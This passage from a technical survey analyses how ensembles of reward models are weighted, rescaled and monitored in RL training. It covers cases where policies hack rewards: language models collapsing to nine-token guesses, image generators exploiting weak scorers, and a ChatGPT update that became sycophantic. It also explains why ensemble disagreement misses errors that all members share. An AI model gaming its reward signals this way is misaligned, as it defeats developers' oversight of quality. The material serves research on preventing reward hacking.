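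For translation into Chinese, Ichihara and colleagues tested the spread and the shortcut separately. They ran GRPO on the plain sum and also on rewards standardised one by one, each with and without a heavy penalty for output in the wrong language. GPT-4o-mini then compared the results with the untrained model's, which were not in Chinese 14.7% of the time:

| Combination | Penalty | Output not in Chinese | Wins against untrained model |
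|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | No | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| Plain sum | Yes | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Standardised rewards | No | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| Standardised rewards | Yes | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Either change alone prevented most of the damage. With the penalty in place, the readability reward still varied more than BLEURT, but this did little harm once the policy could no longer gain by leaving the language. Standardising the rewards is not always enough. Li and colleagues also standardised each reward separately in their mathematics experiments, and the model still collapsed to nine-token guesses. Standardising prevents a member from dominating through scale alone, but some rewards remain harder to earn than others.

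### Two strong and two weak reward models in one sum

Ba and colleagues compare their mixtures mainly by joint domination rate (JDR) and joint collapse rate (JCR), which can cover all four rewards or only some of them. Suppose training changes the scores of four images as follows, relative to the untrained generator's images for the same prompts:

| Image | ICT | HP | CLIP | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
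| 1 | higher | higher | higher | higher |
| 2 | higher | higher | lower | higher |
| 3 | lower | lower | lower | higher |
| 4 | lower | lower | lower | lower |

The JDR for the two strong rewards, ICT and HP, is 50%, because images 1 and 2 improve on both. The JDR and JCR for all four rewards are both 25%. Image 3 counts towards neither rate, although three of its scores fell. If ICT and HP each had an independent 50% chance of rising, their JDR would be 25%.

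The first four columns of results give the share of images that beat the untrained generator on each reward:

| Weights (ICT:HP:CLIP:HPS) | HPS | HP | ICT | CLIP | JDR, ICT and HP | JCR, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1:1 | 82.97% | 52.08% | 51.10% | 47.43% | 26.59% | 3.19% |
| 2:3:2:3 | 86.03% | 56.43% | 50.80% | 46.51% | 28.31% | 2.57% |
| 2:2:3:3 | 84.25% | 56.56% | 50.43% | 46.57% | 26.23% | 2.76% |
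| 4:4:1:1 | 79.90% | 57.23% | 51.96% | 44.12% | 29.53% | 3.74% |
| HP only | 57.29% | 90.26% | 52.45% | 44.30% | 36.15% | 4.11% |

Training with equal weights kept most of the gain on HPS, a weak reward, but lost almost all of the gain on HP, the most accurate one. Training on HPS alone had raised the HPS score on 88.30% of images, and adding the three other members lowered that share by only about 5 percentage points. The share of images with a higher HP score fell from 90.26% when training on HP alone to 52.08% with equal weights.

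A difference in scale may explain what happened to HP. At step 300 of training, the standard deviation of HPS scores among images for the same prompt was 11 to 14 times that of HP scores. Ba and colleagues do not report rescaling the scores before adding them. If they used raw scores, and the gradients differ in size about as much as the spreads do, giving HP four times the weight of HPS still leaves HPS with about three times HP's influence. The optimiser, Adam, would not correct this imbalance, because it adjusts the size of the whole update and not each member's share of it.

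ICT scores were probably hard to raise with this training method, since they rose on only 57% of images even when ICT was the sole reward. Scale cannot explain the ICT result, because ICT scores varied about 9 to 13 times as much as HPS scores.

The 4:4:1:1 mixture cut HPS's share of the weight from 25% to 10%, yet HPS still rose on almost 80% of images, and the JDR for the strong rewards increased by only 3 points. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that modest cuts to an easy reward's weight change little. However, the results do not follow the weights closely. The 2:2:3:3 mixture gave HP a smaller share than equal weights did, but HP's win rate was 4.5 points higher and nearly matched its rate under 4:4:1:1. With one reported result per mixture, variation between training runs could account for much of the apparent benefit.

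It is also unclear whether HPS's gains came from including it in the sum. Ba and colleagues tested "reward soups", which average the added parameters of generators trained on separate rewards. A soup of only the ICT and HP generators beat the untrained generator on HPS for 83.21% of images. Neither generator had trained on HPS, and their individual win rates on it were 48.71% and 57.29%. If the 83.21% figure is correct, a generator can achieve a high win rate on HPS without giving HPS any weight in training.

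The JDR of 36.15% for training on HP alone is probably too low. HP rose on 90.26% of images and ICT on 52.45%, so both must have risen on at least 42.71%, unless the two measures treat ties differently. The corrected figure would strengthen the comparison with the mixtures but shrink the 11-point lead that Ba and colleagues report for their own method (47.98%).

All these measures are circular, since they judge a generator by the same reward models that trained it. Training on HP almost guarantees a high win rate on HP, and therefore helps the JDR for ICT and HP, even if the pictures get worse. Scores from reward models that took no part in the training are a better check:

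| Training | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.744 | 1.150 |
| 1:1:1:1 | 22.690 | 1.146 |
| 4:4:1:1 | 22.705 | 1.157 |
| HPS only | 22.690 | 1.179 |
| HP only | 22.769 | 1.169 |

Measured by PickScore, all four mixtures did worse than no training, equal weights did no better than HPS alone, and HP alone improved the generator. ImageReward gives a different order, with HPS alone ahead of HP alone. The differences are small, and both scoring models were trained on human preferences, so they could share some of HPS's biases.

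Human annotators preferred Ba and colleagues' full method to the 2:3:2:3 mixture in 80% of cases and to the untrained generator in 76%. By this indirect comparison, the mixture was no better than no training. The study's published percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 93, and if each comparison rests on 93 judgements, the gap between 80% and 76% is well within chance. Annotators preferred the full method to HP alone in 61% of cases, which is far enough below 80% to suggest that people did prefer HP alone to the mixture.

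### One target for every prompt

Ba and colleagues do not think that reweighting can solve the problem, because they trace it to the form of the loss:

loss = C − (w₁ × R₁ + … + wₖ × Rₖ)

C, the intended upper limit on the total reward, is the same for every prompt, but prompts differ in how highly an acceptable picture can score. When 50 images from each of 20 prompts were scored with ICT, the range of scores differed clearly between prompts. Suppose acceptable pictures for one prompt score at most 0.7 and C is 1. Ba and colleagues argue that training will keep pushing the score towards 1, which only faulty pictures can approach.

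C cannot cause the hacking, because it is a constant and its gradient is zero. Training with C = 1, C = 100 or no C at all gives exactly the same updates. Prompts do have different ceilings, but training would keep pushing the score up even if they all had the same one, because this loss always falls as the score rises. A constant has no effect in GRPO either, because subtracting the group average removes it.

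A shared target does matter if the loss depends on the distance to it. With a loss of (C − R)², the push on the score is proportional to C − R. If C is 1, a picture at a ceiling of 0.7 gets six times the push of one at a ceiling of 0.95. The push to exceed the ceiling would then be strongest for the prompts with the least room for improvement, as the argument implies.

Ba and colleagues ran two baselines that come close to testing the idea. Both estimated each prompt's ceilings from 50 images generated before training. One combined the ceilings into a weighted target, and the other minimised the squared distance between each reward and its own ceiling. Their JDRs for ICT and HP were 29.84% and 28.25%, about the same as for the ordinary mixtures. The squared-distance version also had a JCR of 6.68%, higher than any mixture's. It cut HPS's win rate to 61.21%, but HP's stayed at 57.23%. Scale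 could again be the reason, since HP scores differ so little that the distance to their ceiling is tiny, which makes the push on HP tiny too.

The annotators' preferences give slightly more support for separate targets. They preferred the full method to the squared-distance baseline in 69% of cases and to the 2:3:2:3 mixture in 80%, so the baseline may have produced better pictures than the mixture. The full method did much better on JDR, but it also removed weak members during training, so this result does not show that separate targets caused the improvement.

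Li and colleagues adapted the full method's reward calculation to language models. In the brevity experiment, Qwen3-1.7B still shortened its answers to nine tokens and solved 15.1% of the problems. Setting targets for individual prompts therefore did not stop the model from taking an easy shortcut, although ceilings can differ little between prompts when rewards can only be 0 or 1.

### Averaging four evaluators

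An ensemble can fail late in training even if none of its members was chosen for being weak. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without showing it the correct answers. The reward was the log probability that an evaluator model, after reading a solution, would answer "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" With the policy as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, as the solutions filled with empty assurances and repetitions of the final answer.

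Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy eventually fell in the same way. They report that the policy had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

This experiment does not isolate a weak member, because Rentschler and Roberts did not remove or reweight any of the four evaluators. SmolLM3 may be the weak member, since accuracy also declined when it was the only evaluator, but accuracy declined when the policy evaluated itself too. The form of the reward makes a shared error more likely than a single bad member. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so raising one evaluator's probability from 50% to 100% adds only 0.17 to the average of four, while raising it from 1% to 50% adds 0.98. Once the most easily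 fooled evaluator is close to 100%, the policy can raise the reward much further only by raising the other evaluators' probabilities. Showing the policy's own evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse, with only a slight loss of accuracy, which also suggests that the problem was a lack of outside information.

### Training on a fixed set of ranked pairs

The experiments above were online, meaning that the policy kept producing new outputs for the members to score, which allows a shortcut to reinforce itself. In Li and colleagues' simplified model, the brief answer starts at 5% of the samples and eventually makes up nearly all of them. If an ensemble instead ranks a set of pairs once, before training, the preferred examples cannot include a shortcut that the initial policy never used.

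A weak member that dominates the summed score can still determine the ranking. In the four-response example, D has the highest sum and A the lowest, so training on this pair teaches the policy to prefer D, even though the strong member scores A higher. Because the set is fixed, training cannot correct such errors in its labels. If the preferred answer is the shorter one in most pairs, the policy may also learn to write answers shorter than any in the set.

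None of these studies trained one policy online and another on fixed pairs with the same ensemble, so the size of the benefit is unknown. In the first phase of training by Ba and colleagues, which they call "offline", only the targets come from images made in advance. The generator still produces new images at every step and follows gradients through the reward models. The closest evidence on ranked pairs is the inpainting work by Yuan and colleagues, where training on pairs ranked by HPSv2 alone still led to reward hacking.

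## How much weight a weak member should get

The best weight for a weak member depends on how large its errors are and how much the other members share them. If a developer knows both, giving the member a small weight is usually slightly better than removing it. In practice, the developer has to estimate both from the outputs of one policy, and the estimates go out of date as training changes that policy. Other methods rescale or cap the members' scores, or switch between members, but few published tests isolate the effect of the weights.

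### When a fourth member helps

Suppose that k members measure the same quality on the same scale and make independent errors with variance σ². The error of their mean then has a variance of σ²/k. A newcomer whose independent errors have variance τ² changes this to

(kσ² + τ²) / (k + 1)²

which is an improvement only if

τ² < σ² × (2 + 1/k)

An ensemble of three can therefore accept a fourth member with up to 2.33 times the error variance of the others. In a very large ensemble, the limit falls to twice their variance.

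Members that differ in quality should get different weights. If their errors are independent, the ensemble's error variance is lowest when each member's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its error variance. The table compares the options for three members with an error variance of 1. The last column uses the earlier normal model, in which quality has a standard deviation of 1 and best-of-16 picks the winner.

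| Ensemble | Weight on the newcomer | Error variance | Winner's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members only | none | 0.333 | 1.53 |
| Newcomer with variance 2, equal weights | 25% | 0.313 | 1.54 |
| Newcomer with variance 2, best weights | 14.3% | 0.286 | 1.56 |
| Newcomer with variance 4, equal weights | 25% | 0.438 | 1.47 |
| Newcomer with variance 4, best weights | 7.7% | 0.308 | 1.54 |

Even for the worse new member, reducing its weight is better than removing it, because an independent score always adds some information. The advantage is small, though, and disappears at twice the ideal weight. For the new member with variance 4, any weight above 15.4% is worse than leaving it out.

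The same calculation gives rough weights for the four image reward models that Ba and colleagues combined. In the normal model, the accuracies of HP (88.5%), ICT (87.6%), HPS (72.9%) and CLIP (60.3%) correspond to error variances of about 0.14, 0.17, 1.3 and 8.9. If the errors were independent and the scores had a common scale, the best weights would be 51% for HP, 43% for ICT, 6% for HPS and 1% for CLIP. Equal weights would make the variance of the combined error about nine times as large. The calculation treats human choices as a perfect measure of quality and ignores that CLIP is meant to measure only the match with the prompt. It still suggests that even the 4:4:1:1 mixture, with 10% each for CLIP and HPS, gave the weak members too much weight.

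### Members that make the same errors

Correlation reduces the value of extra members. Afrin and Shihab express this as an effective number of members. For k members with equal error variances and an average correlation of ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Five members with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.67 independent ones. For members of unequal quality, Afrin and Shihab calculate this effective number by dividing the members' average error variance by the error variance of their mean. The result reflects shared errors but not poor members. In the example above, adding the new member with variance 4 raises the effective number from three to four, even though it makes the equal-weight ensemble less accurate.

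With one strong and one weak member, the weight on the weak one that minimises the variance is

(σ_strong² − ρ × σ_strong × σ_weak) / (σ_strong² + σ_weak² − 2ρ × σ_strong × σ_weak)

where σ_strong and σ_weak are the standard deviations of their errors. The weight reaches zero when ρ equals σ_strong/σ_weak. At that point the weak member's error amounts to the strong member's error plus unrelated noise, so its score adds nothing. The next table assumes that the weak member's errors are twice as large as the strong member's, whose variance is 1:

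| Correlation | Best weight on the weak member | Error variance | Error variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | −33% | 0.80 | 2.05 |

The negative weight in the last row works because both members make the same error and the weak member's is larger, so subtracting part of its score removes some of that error. This may be useful for choosing among a fixed set of outputs, but it is risky in policy training because the policy could earn reward by lowering the weak member's score, including on good outputs. If weights cannot be negative, the best choice in the last row is to drop the weak member.

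A less accurate member can also be the one that should get the largest weight. Suppose three good members each have an error variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between the errors of any two, and a fourth member has an error variance of 2 but its errors are uncorrelated with theirs. The best weights are 30% for the fourth member and 23% for each of the others. The good members make largely the same errors, so the fourth adds more new information than any one of them.

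### What a developer has to know

Calculating any of these weights requires the variances and correlations of the members' errors, which a developer can measure only against some outside record of quality. That record will usually be imperfect, but Afrin and Shihab prove that if its noise is unrelated to the members' errors, it adds the same amount to every estimated variance and covariance. If the weights add up to 100%, the estimated error of every weighted average rises by that same amount. The best weights therefore stay the same, although the ensemble looks less accurate than it is.

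Noise that is related to a member's errors does change the weights. If the outside judge comes from the same model family as one member, the two may overrate the same outputs. That member will then look more accurate than it is and receive too much weight.

The variance also doesn't measure whether a policy can learn to cause an error, so the formulas give a member with random errors the same weight as one with an equally large bias that a policy can exploit. Afrin and Shihab note that choosing weights by covariance does not by itself deal with unobserved bias.

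### Weights fitted to correct answers

A developer can also search directly for the weights that select the best outputs, without estimating variances. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, do this for methods that draw several candidates and choose one. The probability of choosing a candidate rises exponentially with the weighted sum of its scores. They adjust the weights by gradient ascent to maximise the expected true reward on a small set of prompts with known correct answers.

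Wang and colleagues varied the accuracy of a single reward in an experiment where the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B answered multiple-choice science questions. The reward was artificial and marked the correct answer only some of the time. They fitted the weights on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. With the weight on the model's own probabilities fixed, the best non-negative weight on the reward was above zero even when the reward was barely better than chance. It reached zero only when the reward's accuracy fell to about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing on these questions. Below 40%, a negative weight raised accuracy, because the reward had become a fairly reliable sign of a wrong answer. The researchers set the reward's error rate in advance and trained no policy against it, so there was no bias for training to amplify.

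A second experiment used four language models to score answers to school mathematics problems. Each score was the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of the answer. One of the four models also wrote the candidate answers, up to 200 per problem, and the researchers again fitted the weights on 200 problems. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over different numbers of candidates:

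| Model that wrote the answers | No selection | Equal weights | Best simple baseline | Fitted weights | Weights from covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 59.4% | 62.8% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 63.2% | 66.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.3% | 83.7% |

The simple baselines choose the answer with the highest score from one model or the highest plain sum. Fitted weights beat equal weights by 5 to 10 points when one of the three weaker models wrote the answers. They beat the best simple baseline by only 1 to 3 points in those cases, and did not beat it with Phi-3.5-mini. Most of the benefit over equal weights could therefore come from relying less on poor scorers, which a developer could also do by choosing the right single scorer.

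The last column shows that computing weights from estimated covariances can fail. With Gemma's answers, this method did no better than choosing at random. The scores were so highly correlated that the covariance matrix was nearly singular, so small errors in the estimates could produce large errors in the weights. Ignoring the correlations avoided that problem but still solved only 47.1% of the problems. Fitting the weights directly to the same 200 examples was more reliable.

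*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) compares Weaver, a weighted combination of weak verifiers, with a naive ensemble for selecting among sampled answers. For 8-billion-parameter models on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, the paper's fitted curves imply that Weaver leads by about 2.5 points with 10 candidates, but by less than one point with 100.

### Why fitted weights go out of date

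In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the same model wrote the answers used for fitting and for testing. A policy in training gradually becomes a different model. The fitted weights in the mathematics experiment show how much this could matter, because they changed greatly with the model that wrote the answers:

| Model that wrote the answers | Weight on Gemma | Weight on Qwen2 | Weight on Qwen3 | Weight on Phi |
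|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | −0.04 | 2.6 | 10.2 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | −9.4 | −2.4 | 1.9 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −3.6 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.7 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 8.8 |

The best weight for Qwen2 was only 8% of Phi's on Gemma's answers, but 74% of Phi's on Qwen3's answers. Some of this variation is probably noise, because when scores are closely related, many different sets of weights work about equally well. Each model also scored its own answers in one row, and its probabilities may mean something different there.

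If one member's errors grow, weights that were once optimal can make the ensemble less accurate than it would be without that member. In the example with three good members and a newcomer with variance 4, the best weight on the newcomer was 7.7%. Suppose the developer keeps that weight while training moves the policy towards outputs that the newcomer judges less reliably. Once the standard deviation of the newcomer's errors has grown from 2 to 2.9, the ensemble would be more accurate without it. If the standard deviation reaches 6, the ensemble's error variance is 0.50, compared with 0.33 for the three good members alone.

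Optimisation makes this kind of change likely, because the policy moves towards outputs that the weighted sum overrates. A constant weight slows the exploitation of a weak member but sets no limit on it. At a weight of 7.7%, an output that the weak member overrates by 13 points gains one point in the combined score.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested weights that they fitted beforehand and then froze. At each decision, a robot policy proposed 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each. The simulator gave one score for safety and another for progress on the task, which the original method weighted equally. Khattar and colleagues introduced three kinds of error into the simulator, two in the arm's response and one that added noise to object positions, and fitted a separate pair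 of weights for each. They fitted the weights for the arm errors on three tasks and tested them on 57 others, but fitted and tested the weights for noisy positions on the same 60 tasks.

| Error in the simulator | Safe completions, equal weights | Safe completions, fitted weights | Violations, equal weights | Violations, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy object positions | 45.5% | 47.7% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
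| Arm responds too weakly | 54.2% | 48.8% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 52.3% | 53.9% | 5.4% | 4.4% |

Fitting the weights helped most in one group of tasks near a simulated human, where the arm responded too strongly. Safe completions there rose from 34 to 43 out of 50, though the researchers chose this group after seeing the results. Across all test tasks with the same error, the gain was small. When the arm responded too weakly, the fitted weights made both outcomes worse. With noisy positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, which may explain why more runs violated a safety constraint.

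The relative weights may not have caused the decline with the weakly responding arm. The fitted weights there were still close to equal, at 6.8 for safety and 5.4 for progress. But the method picks candidates at random with probabilities that depend on the weighted scores, and the fitted version multiplied the scores by a number three to four times smaller, so it chose high-scoring candidates less consistently. Khattar and colleagues say their comparison tests the whole procedure and does not isolate the relative weights. The policy also stayed fixed, so the experiment tests whether weights carry over to new tasks. Training the policy could add a further change.

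### Rescaling by win rate or rank

Any assigned weight is meaningless if one member's scores vary 100 times as much as another's. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a method called CaPO, which replaces each raw score with an average win rate. For one of N candidates, the new score is the average over the other N − 1 candidates of

1 / (1 + e^−(its score − the other candidate's score))

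CaPO then averages these win rates across the members. It also picks its training pairs from Pareto frontiers, so it does not depend entirely on one combined ranking. A candidate is on the upper frontier if no other candidate is better on every reward. A weak member can still interfere, because the candidate it scores highest is always on that frontier, however badly the other members score it.

The win rate limits the effect of very large scores, but it does not equalise the influence of members whose scores barely differ between candidates. If one member's raw scores for two candidates differ by 0.001, the win rate is 50.02%. If another's differ by 0.08, it is 52.0%. The second member still has about 80 times the influence of the first, as it would in a plain sum. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose CaEN, which scores each candidate by the fraction of the others it beats and ignores the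 margin. With 16 candidates, every member gives its best candidate 1 and its worst 0. Averaging these scores is equivalent to averaging ranks, so a member that barely separates the candidates counts as much as the others.

In reinforcement learning, it also matters whether the developer applies the weights before or after standardising the rewards. GRPO standardises the weighted total, so a lone response that satisfies an easy reward can have an advantage of about 2.65, whatever the weight on that reward. If the developer standardises each reward separately and then applies the weights, a weight of 0.1 reduces the advantage to 0.265. *ReCal* (Yu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses this second order to train a model that decides which other language models should answer a question. It also gives the secondary rewards only when the answer is sufficiently correct, so a response gets no reward for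 format or efficiency alone. The method answered an average of 48.1% of questions correctly across seven datasets, compared with 41.4% for the best earlier method based on reinforcement learning. *ReCal* made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much the weighting contributed.

### Weighting nine image reward models

Yuan and colleagues tested several of these ideas on inpainting. Their basic ensemble chose each training pair by the average rank from all nine reward models. In the linear variant, each member's weight was the GPT-4 rating that the generator had reached when it trained on that member alone. The softmax variant passed these weights through an exponential function, which can exaggerate the differences between them. The table shows GPT-4's ratings of the resulting generators on BrushBench:

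| Variant | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 83.054 | 87.609 |
| Linear weights | 83.479 | 89.190 |
| Softmax weights | 83.136 | 88.145 |
| CaPO | 83.659 | 88.499 |
| CaEN | 83.717 | 88.541 |

Repeated ratings of the equal-weight generators had a standard deviation of 0.886 for BrushNet and 0.291 for FLUX.1 Fill. No gain for BrushNet exceeds one standard deviation. The gains for FLUX.1 Fill are larger than the variation in the ratings, especially the 1.6-point gain from linear weights.

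The linear weights probably did not cause this improvement, because they were almost equal. For FLUX.1 Fill, the ratings used as weights ranged only from 83.9 to 84.7, so each member received between 11.07% and 11.18% of the total weight, compared with 11.11% under equal weighting. With nine members, the average ranks of two candidates are either equal or at least 0.11 apart. With 16 candidates, the linear weights can change that difference by at most 0.04, so they could break ties but could not reverse any other choice. A gain of 1.6 points seems too large to come from breaking ties, and ordinary variation between training runs is a more likely explanation.

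GPT-4 also supplied both the weights and the final rating. If GPT-4 is biased, the weights favour members that share its bias, and its final rating then favours the resulting outputs. For FLUX.1 Fill, the linear variant scored higher than the equal-weight variant on eight of the nine reward models, but these were the ensemble's own members, so their scores do not settle whether linear weighting is better. Yuan and colleagues warn that such simple weighting may make reward hacking worse.

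The results for CaPO and CaEN do not isolate rescaling either. The basic ensemble already used average ranks, which order the candidates the same way as CaEN's scores when the weights are equal. The main difference is in the training loss. DPO keeps rewarding the policy for widening the gap between the preferred and the rejected image. CaPO and CaEN instead set a target for the gap, equal to the difference between the two images' combined scores, and penalise the policy for missing it in either direction. If the members hardly distinguish the two images, the target is small and the loss does little to change the policy. That could reduce reward hacking whatever the weights are.

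CaEN is also a counterexample to the idea that less reliable members should always get less weight. Yuan and colleagues found that it amplified biases common to many of the reward models, so they gave extra weight to CLIPScore and Perception, which score how well a picture matches its text. They had earlier called these two unreliable as evaluators, because a generator trained on pairs chosen by either model could score lower on that same model than the untrained generator did. The extra weight makes sense if the other members largely repeat one another's errors, as in the example of the inaccurate outsider. But the published comparison omits CaEN without the extra weight, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

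### Scores that lose influence as they rise

A fixed weight treats every extra point from a member alike, even when the score is already suspiciously high. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* replaces each score r with

log(1 / (1 + e^−(r − reference)))

and adds up the results. The reference is the score of an acceptable answer to the same prompt. Well below it, one extra point of score adds almost one point to the transformed reward. At the reference it adds about half a point for a small change, and four points above the reference the rate is only 0.018. A member that the policy can easily satisfy therefore loses most of its influence without any change to its weight.

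This helps when a weak member overrates a bad output. In the earlier example, the good output A scored 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, the bad output B scored 0.3, 0.2 and 4.0, and the plain mean chose B. With a reference of zero for every member, the transformed sums are −0.94 for A and −1.17 for B, so A wins. The transformation does not help when the weak member underrates a good output. Output C, with scores of 2.0, 2.1 and −1.0, has a sum of −1.56 and loses to the mediocre output D, which gets 0.5 from every member and has a sum of −1.42. At C's scores, the weak member has about three quarters of the total influence on further training.

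The researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless, using a separate 220-million-parameter reward model for each quality, neither of them deliberately weak. They compared the sum of transformed scores with weighted sums of the raw scores, for which they tried nine weights and kept the best. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the answers beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and its lead was greatest when the policy had moved far from its starting point. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it could share some of the smaller models' errors.

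The choice of reference takes the place of a weight. A lower reference makes a member's score level off sooner and leaves more of the optimisation to the other members, so a developer could set a low reference for a weak member. In tests on helpfulness alone, using zero as the reference for every prompt did worse than leaving the scores unchanged, because a raw score of zero has no fixed meaning. Scale also matters. If a member's scores differ only in the third decimal place, the curve is practically a straight line over that range, so the scores don't level off.

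Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a stricter limit in 2023. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. A trial run without a KL penalty shows the score at which further optimisation stops improving the rating from a gold model. The actual run then tries to reach that score while staying close to the initial policy. Lagrangian relaxation turns this target into a weight that changes during training:

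new weight = old weight + step size × (target − current score)

A member's weight grows while its score is below a target and shrinks once the score is above it. Each member can have its own target, set at the point where its score stops being reliable, so a weak member stops influencing the policy once it reaches that point. If the weight can become negative, training pushes an excessive score back down.

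However, finding the targets requires a trial run and a better source of judgement than the members themselves. The right target for one member may also depend on the others. An aesthetic score might stay reliable up to a higher level if another member scores how well the picture matches its prompt, so targets found in separate trial runs could be wrong for a joint run.

### Choosing one member at a time

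A developer can also train on one member at each step and let an algorithm choose which. *LASeR* (2024) treats this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. A bandit algorithm tries every option, records how well each one performs, and gradually favours the better ones while still occasionally testing the others.

If the algorithm picks each member with a certain probability, the average update is the same as for a sum weighted by those probabilities. Selection is therefore a form of weighting in which the weights can change during training, so a member's weight can fall when it stops being useful. Whether this works depends on how the payoff is defined. If the payoff is the rise in the selected member's own score, the algorithm will favour whichever member's score is easiest to raise, which may well be the weak one's. The algorithm needs a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such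 as accuracy on problems with known answers, and this must be measured repeatedly as the policy changes.

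## Detecting and removing an exploited member

Lowering a member's weight slows the exploitation of its errors but does not stop it, so a developer may prefer to remove the member. The developer must first identify the exploited member, the one whose score rises without a rise in quality, which may not be the least accurate. The developer can record the members' scores without extra computation, but also needs some evidence from outside the ensemble to tell which member the policy is exploiting.

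### Fresh human labels on current outputs

The most direct evidence of exploitation comes from having people compare the current policy's outputs with those of the initial policy or an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). For each pair, the developer records which output the person prefers and which one each member scores higher. Suppose people prefer the new output in only 42% of 200 pairs. The developer then has good reason to suspect a member that scores the new output higher in 93% of them, but not one that does so in 48%.

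The comparison has to include older outputs. If every picture from the current policy is oversaturated, a member that overrates saturation gives all of them a similar undeserved bonus. It may still rank them correctly, so a test on current outputs alone would miss the fault.

For a developer with a small labelling budget, a random sample of outputs is safer for detecting exploitation than a sample of only those on which the members disagree. Labelling the disagreements finds the errors of individual members but misses outputs that all of them overrate. Afrin and Shihab tested a related idea in DPO training, choosing prompts by disagreement in one version and at random in the other. Over three pairs of training runs, a held-out judge rated the disagreement version higher by 0.023 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so they found no reliable benefit.

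Once people have noticed a suspicious feature, they can compare how each member scores similar outputs with and without it, which can show which member rewards it. OpenAI used this method after its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, the company compared outputs from reinforcement learning with and without such words, and found that one reward signal scored answers with creatures higher than otherwise similar ones. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* traces the signal to the training of a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response with that personality as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

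The same test would work for pictures. A developer could increase the saturation of a set of pictures and score both versions with every member. The test requires only that people agree the change is not an improvement. It can also expose an error that every member shares, because all their scores would rise.

### Held-out judges

A model outside the ensemble can compare far more outputs than people can. In the inpainting experiments, GPT-4's ratings revealed the hacking of HPSv2 by falling while scores from four public reward models, including HPSv2 itself, kept rising. Yuan and colleagues added a second judge, Qwen3-VL, which measured a smaller bias in the same direction. GPT-4 rated BrushNet's colours 10.6 points higher after training on HPSv2 than after training on PickScore, while Qwen3-VL rated them only 3.0 points higher.

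A held-out judge is of little use if it shares the exploited member's errors. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User feedback can favour agreeable answers. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI says that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in check.

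The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that neither the usual evaluations nor small user tests gave any warning, although some experts had expressed concern. The user tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they probably had the same bias as the new reward. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days.

### Why disagreement misses shared errors

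If one of three members overrates an output by 3 points and the other two score it correctly, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean is 2. If all three overrate it by 3 points, that distance is 0, although the mean is now wrong by 3 points instead of 1.

Afrin and Shihab derive the general relationship, using this average squared distance as their measure of disagreement. For k members on a common scale, with equal error variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between their errors,

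expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (k − 1)/k

The variance of the mean's error makes up the rest of σ². Each member's error therefore either shows up as disagreement or remains in the ensemble's mean. With four members and an error variance of 1, the split is:

| Correlation between errors | Disagreement | Error variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.925 |

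Falling disagreement during training can mean that the policy has found an error that all the members share. Rising disagreement may come from one exploited member, or only from differences in the members' zero points, which are harmless when the members' scores are averaged.

No other statistic calculated from the scores can solve the problem. To prove this, Afrin and Shihab take any quantity h that varies between outputs and averages zero for the prompt. They add it to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

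score = (quality + h) + (error − h)

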